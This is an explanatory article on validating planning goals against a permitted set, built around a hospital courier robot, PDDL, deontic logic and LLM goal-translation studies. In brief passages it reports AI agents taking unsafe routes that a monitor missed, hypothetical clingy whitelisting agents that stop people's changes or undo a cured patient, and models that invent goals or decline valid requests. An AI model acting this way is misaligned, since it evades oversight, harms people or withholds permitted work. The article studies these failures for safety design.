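# Validating goal specifications against a permitted set in automated planning

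## What a planner is told to do, and where a goal can be checked

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with working out a course of action before carrying it out. A planner program takes a formal description of a situation, a list of possible actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that achieves the goal. The graduate textbook *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2024) lists spacecraft, robots and web services among the systems that researchers have combined with planners.

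A planner cannot check whether its owners would approve of the goal it is given, so if only certain outcomes are acceptable, someone has to build a separate check. This check, called the membership test, is the procedure that decides whether a proposed goal specification belongs to the permitted set. The goal specification is the formal condition that the planner must make true, which may differ from what the requester wants. The permitted set is the collection of goals that the planner may pursue, which the system's owners fix before any request arrives.

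### The planning task

A classical planning task consists of a domain model, an initial state and a goal. The domain model lists the facts that can hold and the actions that can change them. A single fact that is either true or false, such as "the sample is in the lab", is an atom, and a state is the set of atoms that are true at one moment. Each action *a* comes with three sets of atoms: pre(*a*), the preconditions, which must all hold before the action can take place; add(*a*), the atoms that the action makes true; and del(*a*), the atoms that it makes false. Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, a benchmark for turning text into planning problems, write the result of performing *a* in state *s* as

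γ(*s*, *a*) = (*s* − del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

Any fact that an action neither adds nor deletes stays the same. A plan is a finite sequence of actions. It solves the task if each action's preconditions hold when that action is applied and the final state satisfies the goal.

Classical planning makes a set of simplifying assumptions. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, list four: nothing changes except through the planned actions, each action has a predictable outcome, the state is fully observable, and the world is discrete. Nau (2025), in *Deterministic Representation and Acting*, points out that most real environments do not satisfy assumptions of this kind.

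Suppose a hospital courier robot serves a pharmacy, a ward and a lab. It can drive directly between any two of them and can carry a box of medicine or a blood sample, but not both at once. At the start, the robot and the medicine are in the pharmacy and the sample is in the ward.

Twelve atoms describe this world: three for the robot's location, six for the locations of the two items, two for holding one item or the other, and one for an empty hand. Twelve atoms allow 2¹² = 4,096 different sets, but most are nonsensical, such as those that put the robot in two places at once or the sample both in its hand and in the ward. If both items are set down, there are 3 × 3 = 9 arrangements. If the robot holds one item, the other can be in any of 3 places, which adds 2 × 3 = 6 more. The robot can be in any of 3 locations in each of these 15 arrangements, which gives 45 states. Some sequence of actions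 leads from the initial state to each of the 45, so these are the reachable states. The model needs no rule against the other 4,051 sets because, as Ghallab and colleagues explain in their textbook, no plan produces a nonsensical state if the modeller defines the initial state and the actions properly.

Planners commonly read their tasks in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, set out for a planning competition. A domain file contains the predicates and actions, and a problem file contains the objects, the initial state and the goal. For the courier, one action from the domain file and the core of the problem file look like this:

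```
(:action pick
  :parameters (?i - item ?p - place)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?p) (at ?i ?p) (hand-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?i)
               (not (at ?i ?p))
               (not (hand-empty))))

(:init (robot-at pharmacy) (at medicine pharmacy)
       (at sample ward) (hand-empty))
(:goal (at sample lab))
```

Names that begin with a question mark are variables. With two items and three places, there are six versions of `pick`, six of `drop`, and six of `move` between different places, so the robot has 18 actions. In the initial state it can perform three of them: drive to the ward, drive to the lab, or pick up the medicine.

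The shortest plan for this goal has four actions.

| Action | Atoms removed | Atoms added |
|---|---|---|
| move from pharmacy to ward | robot in pharmacy | robot in ward |
| pick up sample in ward | sample in ward, hand empty | holding sample |
| move from ward to lab | robot in ward | robot in lab |
| drop sample in lab | holding sample | sample in lab, hand empty |

The final state contains four atoms: the robot is in the lab, the sample is in the lab, the medicine is in the pharmacy, and the hand is empty. The goal contains only one of them.

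### Goals as partial descriptions

Every state that contains the goal atoms counts as success, whatever else is true in it. If *g* is the set of goal atoms, the set of goal states is S_g = {*s* : *g* ⊆ *s*}. With the sample in the lab, the medicine can be in any of three places or in the robot's hand, and the robot can be in any of three places, so 12 of the 45 reachable states satisfy the courier's goal. Only three of these 12 states have the medicine still in the pharmacy.

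In PDDL, an atom missing from the initial state is false by default, but an atom missing from the goal can be true or false when the plan ends. Leaving `(at medicine pharmacy)` out of the goal therefore allows the medicine to end up anywhere. A planner that isn't looking for the shortest plan could solve the task in six actions by having the robot carry the medicine to the ward, drop it there, pick up the sample and take the sample to the lab.

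Adding an atom to a goal either shrinks the set of goal states or leaves it unchanged. If the goal also requires the medicine to be in the pharmacy, 3 states remain. All 45 states satisfy a goal with no atoms, so a plan with no actions solves it. A goal that requires the sample to be both in the lab and in the robot's hand is valid PDDL, but no reachable state satisfies it.

The courier's goal is an achievement goal. *Initial States and Goals*, a page in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, defines an achievement goal as a proposition that must be true in the final state. A maintenance goal, which is often about safety, must be true in every state along the way. Adding the medicine's location to an achievement goal does not make it a maintenance goal. The robot could take the medicine to the ward, deliver the sample to the lab, go back for the medicine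 and return it to the pharmacy. Both goal atoms are true after ten actions, but the medicine is missing from the pharmacy in all nine states in between.

The safety constraints in the 1998 version of PDDL would have allowed this plan. According to the manual by Ghallab and colleagues, a plan could violate such a constraint partway through as long as the constraint was true again at the end. Ruling out the detour requires a constraint on the route.

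### A correct plan for a wrong goal

A plan is a solution if its actions are feasible and the goal is true at the end. The definition does not require the goal to be the right one. The designers of PDDL intended this neutrality, at least for the domain. Ghallab and colleagues wrote that the language should express the "physics" of a domain, meaning which predicates there are, which actions are possible and what their effects are. Physics in this sense does not include rules about who may request which goals.

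Suppose a nurse asks for the sample to go to the lab, but an error between the request and the problem file produces `(:goal (at medicine lab))`. The planner returns three actions: pick up the medicine, drive to the lab, and drop it. All preconditions hold and the final state contains the goal atom, so the plan passes any test of planning correctness. But the pharmacy has lost its medicine, and the sample is still in the ward. A better planner would only find the same plan sooner, because the error is in the goal.

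Zuo and colleagues measured errors of this sort by having language models translate written descriptions into PDDL problems. They tested whether a parser could read the output, whether a planner could solve it, and whether it matched the described problem. For GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the figures were 96.1%, 94.4% and 24.8%, so about 70% of its outputs were solvable but did not match the description. This overstates how often the goal was wrong, because the test also covered the initial state and many errors came from needless type declarations. Newer models also do better. Balyo and colleagues found 92% to 96% of answers correct with models from 2025 when the models had to translate only the goal. Even so, solvability does not show that the goal is right, because a planner can also solve the wrong problem.

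A goal can also be wrong because it isn't permitted, even when it specifies exactly what a person wants. For example, someone may want the medicine in the lab when the hospital does not allow it there. The membership test is meant to catch this error. It catches a translation error only if the mistaken goal falls outside the permitted set. If the hospital permits deliveries of medicine to the lab, the nurse's mistranslated request passes the test.

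### Five points at which a check can act

The earliest point at which a goal can be checked is the request. A check there can use information that is later lost, such as who is asking, in what role and in what words. If the person is still available, the system can also ask what they meant. But the formal goal does not exist yet, so the check cannot catch errors made in writing it. Balyo and colleagues gave six language models 90 requests, 45 of which could not be expressed as PDDL goals in the given domain. Each model still produced a goal for between two and four of those 45. The wording of such a request may be acceptable, and the error may arise only when a model translates it into predicates that do not fit.

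Once the formal goal is written, a check can examine exactly what the planner will receive, before any search begins. The test for membership in the permitted set belongs here, whether the owners defined that set by a list or by a rule. A check for impossible goals also fits here. *RoboPlayground* (2026), which describes a system for evaluating robots, has a validator that builds a graph of which object supports which. The validator detects circular arrangements, where A supports B, B supports C and C supports A, and verifies that every movable object rests, directly or through other objects, on a fixed surface such as a table. These checks establish whether a goal is possible, but not whether it is permitted. The goal's atoms also don't record what was wanted, so `(at medicine lab)` can look correct on its own even if the request was for something else. The atoms don't specify how the planner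 will reach the goal either, so a check that has only `(at sample lab)` cannot determine whether the medicine will stay where it is.

A finished plan shows the route to the goal, at least as the domain model predicts it. *SCOPE* (2026) uses a validator in the style of VAL, a program for checking PDDL plans. The validator checks each action in turn, confirming that its preconditions hold and that all objects exist and have the right type, and then compares the final state with the goal in the problem file. If a check fails, it reports which action failed, which predicates were missing and which goals remain unmet. The three-action medicine plan would pass, because the validator checks it against the same wrong goal that the planner used. It would fail if the owners had added a safety property, a condition that must hold throughout a plan, requiring the medicine to stay in the pharmacy.

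Approving a plan covers only that plan, and the planner may return a different one later. *Goal-constrained Planning Domain Model Verification of Safety Properties* (2018) defines a domain as safe only if every plan that a sound planner can produce from it satisfies the safety property.

During execution, a check can use the observed state instead of the predicted one. The simplest procedure in the textbook by Ghallab and colleagues observes the state before each action and stops with a failure if the next action is not applicable. Adding one line makes it also test the goal at the end. Another procedure in the book tests the goal before every action. If a nurse carried the sample to the lab while the robot was on its way to the ward, the simplest procedure would report a failure when the robot found nothing to pick up, but the second would stop with success.

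Authority can also be checked during execution. The validator in *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) compares an action's arguments with the required format, its preconditions with the current state, and the action itself with the application's authorisation rules. Checks at this point tend to take actions one at a time, when some may already be irreversible. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies of agents built on language models. In one of the studies, a monitor stopped 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents finished fewer than one task in twenty both correctly and without a safety violation, because they turned to unsafe routes that the monitor did not block. These numbers come from a single study whose agents were not classical planners, so they may not apply to a courier robot. The same difficulty probably does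 apply, because picking up the medicine is an ordinary step in many deliveries and does not by itself show where the medicine will end up.

The last point for a check is when the goal changes after the original one has passed, which can happen without a new request. Ghallab and colleagues describe subgoaling, in which a system saves planning time by giving the planner an intermediate goal on the way to the final one, and formulates the next one once that is achieved. The courier might first plan for `(holding sample)` and only afterwards for `(at sample lab)`. In the video game *Killzone 2*, a planner of this kind runs several times per second to handle short-term objectives such as getting to shelter, which is far too fast for a person to approve each goal. A check at this point can compare the new goal with the permitted set and with the goal it is meant to advance, but not with a request,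 because nobody asked for the robot to hold the sample.

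## Writing down the permitted goals

The membership test compares a proposed goal with the permitted set, so the owners have to write that set in a form a program can use. They could approve or reject every possible goal individually for a very small system, but for a larger one they need a description that covers many goals at once, including goals they have never looked at.

### How many goals there are to rule on

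Any of the 4,096 sets of the courier's atoms, including the empty set, can serve as a goal, but most are impossible. A possible goal can name one of three locations for the robot or none, which gives 4 options. If the goal doesn't require the robot to hold anything, it can name one of three places or none for each item, and can mention the empty hand or not, which gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 options. If it requires the robot to hold one of the two items, it can name one of three places or none for the other, which gives 2 × 4 = 8 options. In total, 4 × (32 + 8) = 160 goals hold in at least one reachable state.

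Some of these 160 goals differ only in wording. If a goal specifies a location for both items, the hand has to be empty, so adding `(hand-empty)` changes nothing. There are 9 ways to place both items and 4 options for the robot, so 36 goals are duplicates. No two of the other 124 hold in exactly the same reachable states.

A pharmacist could go through 124 goals in an afternoon. With ten items instead of two, there would be about 18.6 million. PDDL also has "or" and "not", and a goal that uses them can pick out any set of reachable states. The courier's 45 states have 2⁴⁵ subsets, or about 35 trillion.

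Suppose the hospital permits four goals:

| Permitted goal | Reachable states that satisfy it |
|---|---|
| `(at medicine ward)` | 12 |
| `(at sample lab)` | 12 |
| `(robot-at pharmacy)` | 15 |
| `(and (at medicine ward) (at sample lab))` | 3 |

### Four ways to define the set

The hospital could store these four goals as a list. Anyone can read a list and see exactly what it permits, and adding an entry has no effect on the others. But lists can get long, and few people will carefully read several thousand entries. A hospital with 5 medicines and 12 wards needs 60 entries just for single deliveries of medicine, and every new ward adds 5 more.

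A template replaces many entries with one pattern that has typed slots. For example, `(at ?d - drug ?w - ward)` covers all 60 deliveries in one line. A template's safety depends on how narrow its types are. If the hospital writes `(at ?i - item ?p - place)` for the courier, it permits six goals when it wanted two, and one of the extra four is medicine in the lab. Narrow types avoid this, but the permitted goals still depend on which objects are listed under each type. When a stock clerk registers a new controlled drug under `drug`, the robot is allowed to deliver it to any of the 12 wards, and the clerk may not know this.

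A grammar is a set of rules for building goals out of parts. This one uses the hospital's three single goals:

```
goal   ::= single | goal "and" goal
single ::= medicine in ward | sample in lab | robot in pharmacy
```

Unlike a template with a fixed number of slots, a grammar can describe goals of any length, such as deliveries to however many wards need one. But it is hard to tell from the rules what they will generate. The two lines above generate infinitely many strings with seven different meanings: three single goals, three pairs, and all three together. The hospital wanted to permit only four of these. A grammar also restricts how a goal is written, so it can exclude a permitted goal that someone phrases differently. For example, adding `(hand-empty)` to the fourth permitted goal does not change its meaning, but no rule here generates that version.

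The hospital could instead state a logical condition that every goal has to meet, for example that the medicine must not end up in the lab. This stays short however much the hospital grows, and it applies to goals of any form, including the 35 trillion. But it is easy to write ambiguously. If the condition is that no goal may *require* the medicine to be in the lab, 100 of the 124 goals meet it. If every goal must *guarantee* that the medicine is somewhere else, only 64 do. The other 36 goals allow the medicine to be in the lab without requiring it. They include two of the hospital's own four, putting the sample in the lab and the robot in the pharmacy, since either can be achieved while the medicine is in the lab. The looser condition lets the planner leave the medicine there while pursuing some other goal, while the stricter one means staff have to specify the medicine's location in every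 request.

Whichever version the hospital picks, a condition excludes only the goals its author thought to exclude. It helps to combine methods, using templates to generate a manageable number of candidates and then a condition to remove the unintended ones that the templates' types allow.

### Goals that nobody foresaw

A system with a closed goal space refuses every goal outside the permitted set, while one with an open goal space accepts every goal that nobody has forbidden. If the owners specified the goals correctly, both systems treat foreseen goals the same way, so the choice between them matters for goals nobody foresaw.

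If the robot received `(holding sample)` as its final goal, it would pick up the blood sample and keep it, so the lab would never test it. With the hospital's list and a closed space, the system rejects this goal, even though nobody wrote a rule about it. The system accepts it with an open space that prohibits only goals requiring medicine in the lab. Out of 124 goals, the closed design accepts 4 and the open design accepts 100.

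Unforeseen goals can also be reasonable. If the sample is mislabeled, ward staff may want it back, but `(at sample ward)` isn't on the list. The closed design refuses this goal, a false rejection, while the open design accepts it.

False rejections are easier to notice than false acceptances. A nurse whose request fails will complain, and the owners can add the missing goal, but a false acceptance may go unnoticed until somebody looks for the sample. This favours closed goal spaces wherever a wrong outcome is worse than a delay. A closed space can still be permissive, however, as the template with `item` and `place` defines one that includes medicine in the lab. Owners who get tired of complaints may well widen their templates until the closed space accepts nearly as much as an open one.

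### Weak and strong permission

Philosophers had a version of this distinction long before anyone needed it for planners. Deontic logic is the study of reasoning about what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. As Hansen and van der Torre (2008), in *Multiagent Games with Permissive Norms*, recount, Georg Henrik von Wright founded it in 1951 with the observation that permission relates to obligation as possibility relates to necessity. In symbols,

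P*p* = ¬O¬*p*

so that *p* is permitted if there is no obligation to avoid it. Permission in this sense is only the absence of a prohibition. Von Wright soon concluded that there was more than one kind. An act is permitted in the weak sense if it is not forbidden. It is permitted in the strong sense if it is not forbidden and is also "subject to norm", meaning roughly that someone with the authority to do so has ruled on it.

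An open goal space uses weak permission. The robot may pursue `(holding sample)` because no rule mentions it. A list in a closed space uses strong permission, since each goal is allowed by an entry that grants it. Templates and grammars also grant permission, but to a whole class of goals at once, so the owners may never have seen the particular goal that arrives. In a closed space, weak and strong permission cover the same goals, because every goal without a grant is forbidden.

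A logical condition can implement either kind of permission. If the owners use it to filter out bad goals, the remaining goals have only weak permission. If they declare that every goal meeting the condition is permitted, the system accepts exactly the same goals, now with strong permission. Nobody has examined `(holding sample)` in either case, so the value of strong permission depends on how carefully the owners considered the goals before granting it.

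Ross (1968), in *Directives and Norms*, did not accept strong permission as a separate concept. He disputed von Wright's claim that permission cannot be defined as the negation of obligation. Whichever view is correct, the owners of a planner have to decide what happens to a goal that no rule mentions.

The hospital has to word its ban on unlisted goals carefully. The obvious wording is "all goals are forbidden" followed by "the sample may go to the lab", but read literally, these two rules contradict each other. This matters in input/output logic, a formal theory that works out what a set of norms requires or allows in a given situation. According to *A theory of permission based on the notion of derogation* (2010), the version that Makinson and van der Torre published in 2003 treats the whole code as inconsistent if an explicit permission conflicts with its obligations. The 2010 paper proposes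 an alternative based on derogation, in which one norm can partly cancel another. *Permissive and regulative norms in deontic logic* (Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre, 2024) extended the 2003 account to the whole family of input/output logics. The hospital can avoid the contradiction with a single rule, "every goal outside this list is forbidden", or by stating that specific permissions override the general ban.

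### Two permitted goals do not make a permitted pair

The grammar above automatically allows permitted goals to be combined. If the sample may go to the lab and the robot may return to the pharmacy, a request for both is also allowed. An example in *Planning Task Shielding* (Pozanco, Totis and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can go wrong.

The example is an approval workflow written as a planning task. One action completes an application once the documents are in, another approves a completed application directly, and a third escalates a case if there are concerns about the client. Approval and escalation are both ordinary outcomes, but an application that is both approved and escalated is a flaw, because the client has been approved while the concerns are still open. If the documents are in and there are concerns about the client, three actions lead to this flaw: completing the application,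 escalating it, and approving it directly.

If a permitted set contained `granted_approval` and `escalated` and allowed any combination of its members, it would therefore authorise a planner to aim for the flawed state. In standard deontic logic, with P defined as above, P*p* and P*q* do not imply P(*p* ∧ *q*), just as going to a party and staying at home can each be possible without being possible together.

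This is why the hospital's list has a separate entry for both deliveries together. The system refuses the three other combinations of the list's single goals because they have no entry. One of these, having the medicine in the ward and the robot back in the pharmacy, is harmless, so refusing it is a false rejection. Listing every acceptable combination soon becomes impractical, since *n* single goals have 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty combinations, which is 7 for three goals and 1,048,575 for twenty. Owners could instead review only the 190 pairs among twenty goals, but they might miss a conflict that arises only when three goals are combined.

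Permitting a combination of goals also does not permit each part on its own. A hospital that permits "sample in the lab and medicine in the pharmacy" has not approved "sample in the lab" alone, because a plan could meet that goal and still leave the medicine in the lab.

Refusing a combination as a goal doesn't stop the system from reaching the state it describes. In the workflow, a planner could escalate an application to satisfy one request and approve it to satisfy a later one. Each goal passes the membership test, but the application ends up both approved and escalated. Even a single request for approval allows the three-action plan, although a planner looking for the shortest one would skip the escalation. To exclude the state, the owners have to constrain the plans or change the actions, as Pozanco and colleagues do when they repair such workflows automatically.

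### Permitting changes instead of goals

Owners can also permit certain kinds of change to the world, whatever goal those changes serve. *Worrying about the Vase* (2018), by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner under the pen name TurnTrout, proposed this for agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. Turner was concerned about side effects, such as a robot knocking over a vase that stands on its shortest path. Nobody can list every harmful side effect, so he suggested allowing a few kinds of change and penalising all others.

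The agent divides what it observes into objects and assigns probabilities to what each object might be. If its action makes it believe that a vase has become a pile of shards, probability moves from "vase" to "shards", and the agent receives a penalty proportional to the amount moved. It receives no penalty for changes on the whitelist, which it learns from examples of acceptable changes. Each whitelist entry has a direction, so an entry that permits mending a vase does not permit breaking one. The agent still receives its ordinary reward.

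TurnTrout compared a standard learning agent with a whitelisting one in 100 randomly generated grid worlds, rewarding both only for reaching a goal square quickly. At reasonable levels of simulated sensor noise, the whitelisting agent completed every world without side effects, while the standard agent broke more than 80 vases. The test was small, and it was easier than a real robot's task because the simulation had already divided the world into objects, which a real robot would have to do itself.

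The courier example shows the difference between whitelisting changes and whitelisting goals. Suppose the robot may drive anywhere, pick up the medicine only in the pharmacy and drop it only in the ward, and pick up the sample only in the ward and drop it only in the lab. These rules leave 10 of its 18 actions and 24 of its 45 reachable states. The medicine isn't in the lab in any of those states, so the robot can't deliver it there, however someone words the request. But `(holding sample)` is still achievable. The rules also permit the six-action plan that takes the medicine to the ward when a nurse asked only for the sample to go to the lab, because each step is an allowed change. Under these rules, the robot also can't return the medicine to the pharmacy if the ward cancels its order after the robot has picked it up.

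This version forbids unlisted changes outright. The original proposal only penalized them, and TurnTrout saw an advantage in letting an agent accept an unknown effect in return for a large reward. That is a weakness for owners who want to rule out certain outcomes altogether.

TurnTrout considered "clinginess" the deepest problem with his proposal. An agent penalised for every unlisted change has a reason to stop other people from making such changes, and might put objects into protected storage to preserve them. One commenter called this the most damning failure, because a safeguard should not make a well-behaved system behave badly. Another suggested penalising only changes that would not have happened if the agent had done nothing. TurnTrout replied that people react to what an agent does, so the agent would still be penalised for their reactions. A classical planner mostly avoids this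 problem if its rules apply only to its own actions.

The objection about delayed effects is harder to answer. A commenter pointed out that if the penalty covers only immediate changes, the agent has no reason to prevent all the vases from falling over after it finishes. If the penalty covers long-term changes, the agent may try to undo the consequences of its success, for instance by curing a patient and then killing them, because a living patient goes on to cause many unlisted changes. The courier's rules cover only immediate changes. The domain model has no atom to record that the medicine spoils after six hours in a warm ward, so neither a list of goals nor a list of changes can exclude it.

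Another objection was that some tasks consist largely of side effects. An agent told to make money or win a war must understand in detail which effects its user would accept, and an agent that understood this would hardly need a whitelist. TurnTrout answered that the penalty is a backup for cases where nobody is sure the agent has that understanding. The objection is weaker for a courier, whose useful changes fit on a short list.

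### A goal catalogue in orbit

NASA flew a planner with a largely fixed catalogue of goals on Earth Observing-1, a satellite launched in November 2000. *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005) describes the software agent that engineers added to the satellite after launch. The ground team sent up a list of targets, such as Mount Etna, as high-level goals. The planner, CASPER, then scheduled images of them within limits on power, memory and time.

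Onboard programs can add goals to the list the ground team sent. After each observation, they search the image for particular events. If they detect fresh lava, they generate a goal to keep monitoring the volcano. If they detect a flood, they can generate a goal to photograph the adjacent regions on later orbits to see how far the water extends. A satellite like this has about eight contacts a day with the ground, of about ten minutes each, so waiting for a person to approve every follow-up would often mean missing the event.

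The catalogue combines a list written by the ground team with templates, such as "photograph this place again", that the detectors fill in. The goal space is effectively closed, because the detectors can produce only the kinds of request that their programmers built in. A detector that mistakes a hot roof for lava would still generate a permitted kind of goal, but for the wrong place. On this mission, that mistake would probably waste an image. The same design would be riskier in a hospital that let an image classifier decide which objects count as medicine.

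The agent first triggered its own follow-up observations in April 2004, and the engineering magazine Tech Briefs later reported that it had been flying for a decade. This is good evidence that a closed catalogue can be useful for years. It is weaker evidence for catalogues in systems that take requests from the public, because the satellite's goals came from its science team and detectors.

### Who may amend the set

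The satellite's operators could quickly add a target to the catalogue by including one more goal in a transmission from the ground. Adding a new kind of detector took much longer because it required new software. Chien and colleagues report that each software build typically needed 100 system-level tests on workstations before moving to more realistic testbeds, so testing took weeks or months. Spacecraft engineers, operations staff and the agent's developers all reviewed its safeguards. Other owners can copy this arrangement by letting ordinary staff fill the slots of an existing template and requiring a slower review for new templates.

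Von Wright's analysis of norms suggests what an entry in the set should record. In *The Analysis of Norms*, he distinguishes six components of a prescription, a term that covers permissions as well as commands. For one of the courier's goals they might look like this:

| Component | Example |
|---|---|
| Character | permission |
| Content | sample in the lab |
| Condition of application | the lab is open |
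| Authority | head of the laboratory |
| Subject | the courier robot |
| Occasion | any delivery this year |

A bare list of goals records only the content. Without the authority, nobody can tell later whether the person who added an entry had the right to, or whom to ask before removing it. A permission granted for one emergency also stays in force indefinitely if the list omits the occasion. Von Wright adds that every prescription needs promulgation, which means telling its subjects about it. For a robot, an amended set must reach every running copy of the software, and a satellite may have to wait hours for its next contact.

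The person who requests a goal should not be able to add it to the permitted set without someone else's approval. Otherwise, requesters could permit any goal they wanted. The same applies to indirect changes, which can alter the permitted set without any edit to the list. Registering an object under a type changes what the templates permit, and editing the domain model can change what `(at sample lab)` means.

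Software can still help find missing entries. TurnTrout suggested that an agent could notice when many otherwise good plans need the same unlisted change and ask for permission to add it. He wanted the agent to be indifferent to the answer, so that it would have no reason to manipulate the person deciding. He also warned that even careful reviewers would approve some extensions by mistake. For the courier, a log of refused requests would serve much the same purpose. If the ward asks for mislabelled samples back every week, the head of the laboratory can see the pattern and decide whether `(at sample ward)` should become the fifth permitted goal.

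## Turning a request into a formal goal that can be checked

When a nurse asks the courier to take blood to the lab, a program has to turn her words into a goal specification, such as `(at sample lab)`. Let *r* be her request, τ(*r*) the goal that the program writes and *P* the permitted set. The membership test checks only whether τ(*r*) ∈ *P*, so a goal can pass even if it isn't what she meant.

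The test doesn't catch a translation error if the wrong goal is also permitted. Suppose the nurse writes "don't take the sample to the lab yet, the label is wrong" and the translator drops the "don't". The result is `(at sample lab)`, which is in the permitted set, so the robot delivers a mislabelled sample. The test still keeps every goal outside the set from reaching the planner, however poor the translation, but it can let through a goal that the hospital generally allows and that nobody wanted in this case.

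Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck in checking plans made by language-model agents, because a verifier given a wrong formula can report no violation for an unsafe plan. Of the 38 studies in their review, 15 mainly concern verification and only 8 concern specification.

### Four ways from words to a goal

The hospital could avoid translation by giving staff a menu with four buttons, one for each permitted goal. This would prevent translation errors, although a nurse could still press the wrong button. Menus suit short lists. With sixty possible medicine deliveries, staff would need to choose the drug and the ward in separate steps, and they could not make a request that the menu's designer did not foresee.

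With templates, a language model reads the request, picks a pattern and fills its slots. For `(at ?d - drug ?w - ward)`, it chooses one of 5 drugs and one of 12 wards, and ordinary code confirms that both exist and have the right type. Dantas and colleagues describe NL2LTL, a package that does this for temporal logic by sorting each instruction into one of a set of standard patterns. The model can still choose the wrong value for a slot. If the nurse asks for ward 7 and the model fills in ward 1, the goal passes the membership test because all 60 ways of filling the slots are permitted.

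A grammar can also restrict what the model writes. A language model produces text in small pieces, choosing each from many candidates. Constrained decoding removes the candidates that would break the grammar, so the output always parses. A grammar that covers PDDL in general adds little, because current models rarely make syntax errors. In the tests by Balyo and colleagues, one answer out of 540 had invalid syntax. A grammar that generates only permitted goals is more useful, because it prevents any other goal from reaching the planner.

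This stricter grammar has a drawback, which templates share. Suppose someone asks for the medicine to go to the lab, but the model can write only the hospital's four goals. It has to pick one of them, perhaps `(at medicine ward)`, and the robot takes the medicine to the wrong place. A model that could write any PDDL would probably have written `(at medicine lab)`, which the membership test would have rejected. The owners can prevent the wrong delivery by adding a fifth output that means "none of these", although the model then has to recognise when to use it.

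Free generation of PDDL relies most heavily on the membership test, but it also makes errors more likely to fall outside the permitted set, where the test can catch them. Only 4 of the courier's 124 distinct goals are permitted, so the test would almost always reject a goal picked at random. It is less likely to catch a real error, because a translator is more likely to confuse two ordinary deliveries, which are permitted, than to produce a bizarre goal.

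*PDDL-ART* (Kamale and Berenson, 2026) takes free generation further by having the model write the domain file as well as the problem file. The model, which handles both images and text, works from one demonstration of a robot task, a short description and a list of action names. A parser checks the syntax, and a planner then looks for a plan. If the planner finds no plan, or if an empty plan already solves the task, the system sends the files back for correction. The model also checks the initial state against the first camera image, and the plan against the description. In simulated engine maintenance and household tasks, the system succeeded 93.3% of the time, compared with 78.3% for the best alternative.

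The hospital could copy the test for empty plans, which takes little compute. If the translator turns "take the sample to the lab" into `(at sample ward)`, the goal is already true, and the empty plan reveals the error. The test would flag any of the 14 distinct goals that hold in the courier's initial state but miss the other 110, including `(at medicine lab)`. The hospital should not copy the generated domain file, because a translator that writes its own actions also determines what `(at sample lab)` means. A permitted set is only meaningful if the owners fix the domain model beforehand.

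### Ninety requests from a games company

Balyo and colleagues work at Filuta AI, where planners help to test video games. The initial state of a test comes directly from the game, and an expert writes the domain model once, so only the goal has to be written for each new test. The company's staff wrote the study's 90 requests in plain English, and more than half came from people who had never used PDDL and could not see the domain models.

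Of the 45 inexpressible requests, 12 concern a first-person shooter and 33 concern real-time strategy. "Hide under a staircase" can't be expressed because it needs a predicate that the shooter's domain lacks. Eliminating two bots within ten seconds needs a way to measure time. A request to verify that a player can't build research level 8 before level 6 is a claim about every possible plan, but a goal describes only the state in which one plan should end. The staff also made one request ambiguous on purpose, by asking for an army of five tanks without saying what counts as a tank.

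Each model received the domain file, the list of objects with their types and the request. The prompt listed four reasons why a goal might be inexpressible: the planning formalism can't represent it, the domain has no matching predicate, the objects are missing, or the wording is too ambiguous. In any of these cases the model was to begin its answer with "Goal cannot be expressed" and explain why in two or three sentences. Otherwise it was to return only the goal.

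An earlier version of this prompt, which didn't list the reasons, often led models to invent goals for requests that can't be expressed formally. Another version included the whole problem file, and accuracy dropped when the file was long. The error rates below depend on the prompt as well as the model, so a hospital that writes its own prompt has to measure its own error rates.

| Model | Correct | Average time | Goal written for an inexpressible request | Expressible request declined | Other errors |
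|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 1.6 s | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| o3 | 93% | 11.5 s | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 15.8 s | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 5.5 s | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 8.3 s | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93% | 4.1 s | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Balyo and colleagues did not publish the last column, which is calculated by subtracting the errors they list from the total number of errors that each percentage implies. One of these six errors, by Claude Opus 4, was the answer with invalid syntax. The other five appear to be valid goals with the wrong meaning. They make up only five of the 270 answers to expressible requests, but they are the hardest errors to notice because they look like any other goal.

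An expert in PDDL reviewed every goal that did not exactly match a reference answer. For the requests that could not be expressed as formal goals, a program checked only whether the model had declined, so a model could decline for the wrong reason and still score a point.

These tests measure whether a model can recognise what PDDL cannot express, not whether it can recognise what is permitted. The prompt contained no permitted set for the models to apply. `(at medicine lab)` is easy to express in the courier's domain, so a perfect translator in this experiment would write it whether or not it was permitted. Another request, to destroy your own infantry building, counted as inexpressible only because the domain model lacked the necessary pieces. If the modeller later added them, the same request would go through. A translator's refusals therefore keep out bad goals only where the domain model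 happens to lack the means to express them.

### Results from 2024 and 2026

The best-known results on this kind of translation are much worse. On the 2024 Planetarium benchmark, GPT-4o got 24.8% of the problems right. The best result Zuo and colleagues obtained was 34.2%, with Gemma 2 27B, an open model they had trained further on similar problems.

The two tasks differ in several ways. Planetarium also tests the initial state, so its files are long. More than half of its problems about stacking blocks contain between 41 and 60 facts, and one missing fact can make the whole answer wrong. Many descriptions were abstract. For example, a model might be told to turn every stack of blocks upside down and have to work out which block ends up on which. Accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored the needless type declarations.

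Planetarium was easier in other respects. Its text came from templates rather than game testers, it covered only three domains, and every description had a correct translation, so declining to translate was never the right response.

In their 2026 review, Dantas and colleagues still put the rate of correct translation into PDDL at 24.8% to 34.2%. They rated their certainty in this range "Very Low", their lowest grade, because it rests on one benchmark. The grade means that further studies are likely to find substantially different figures.

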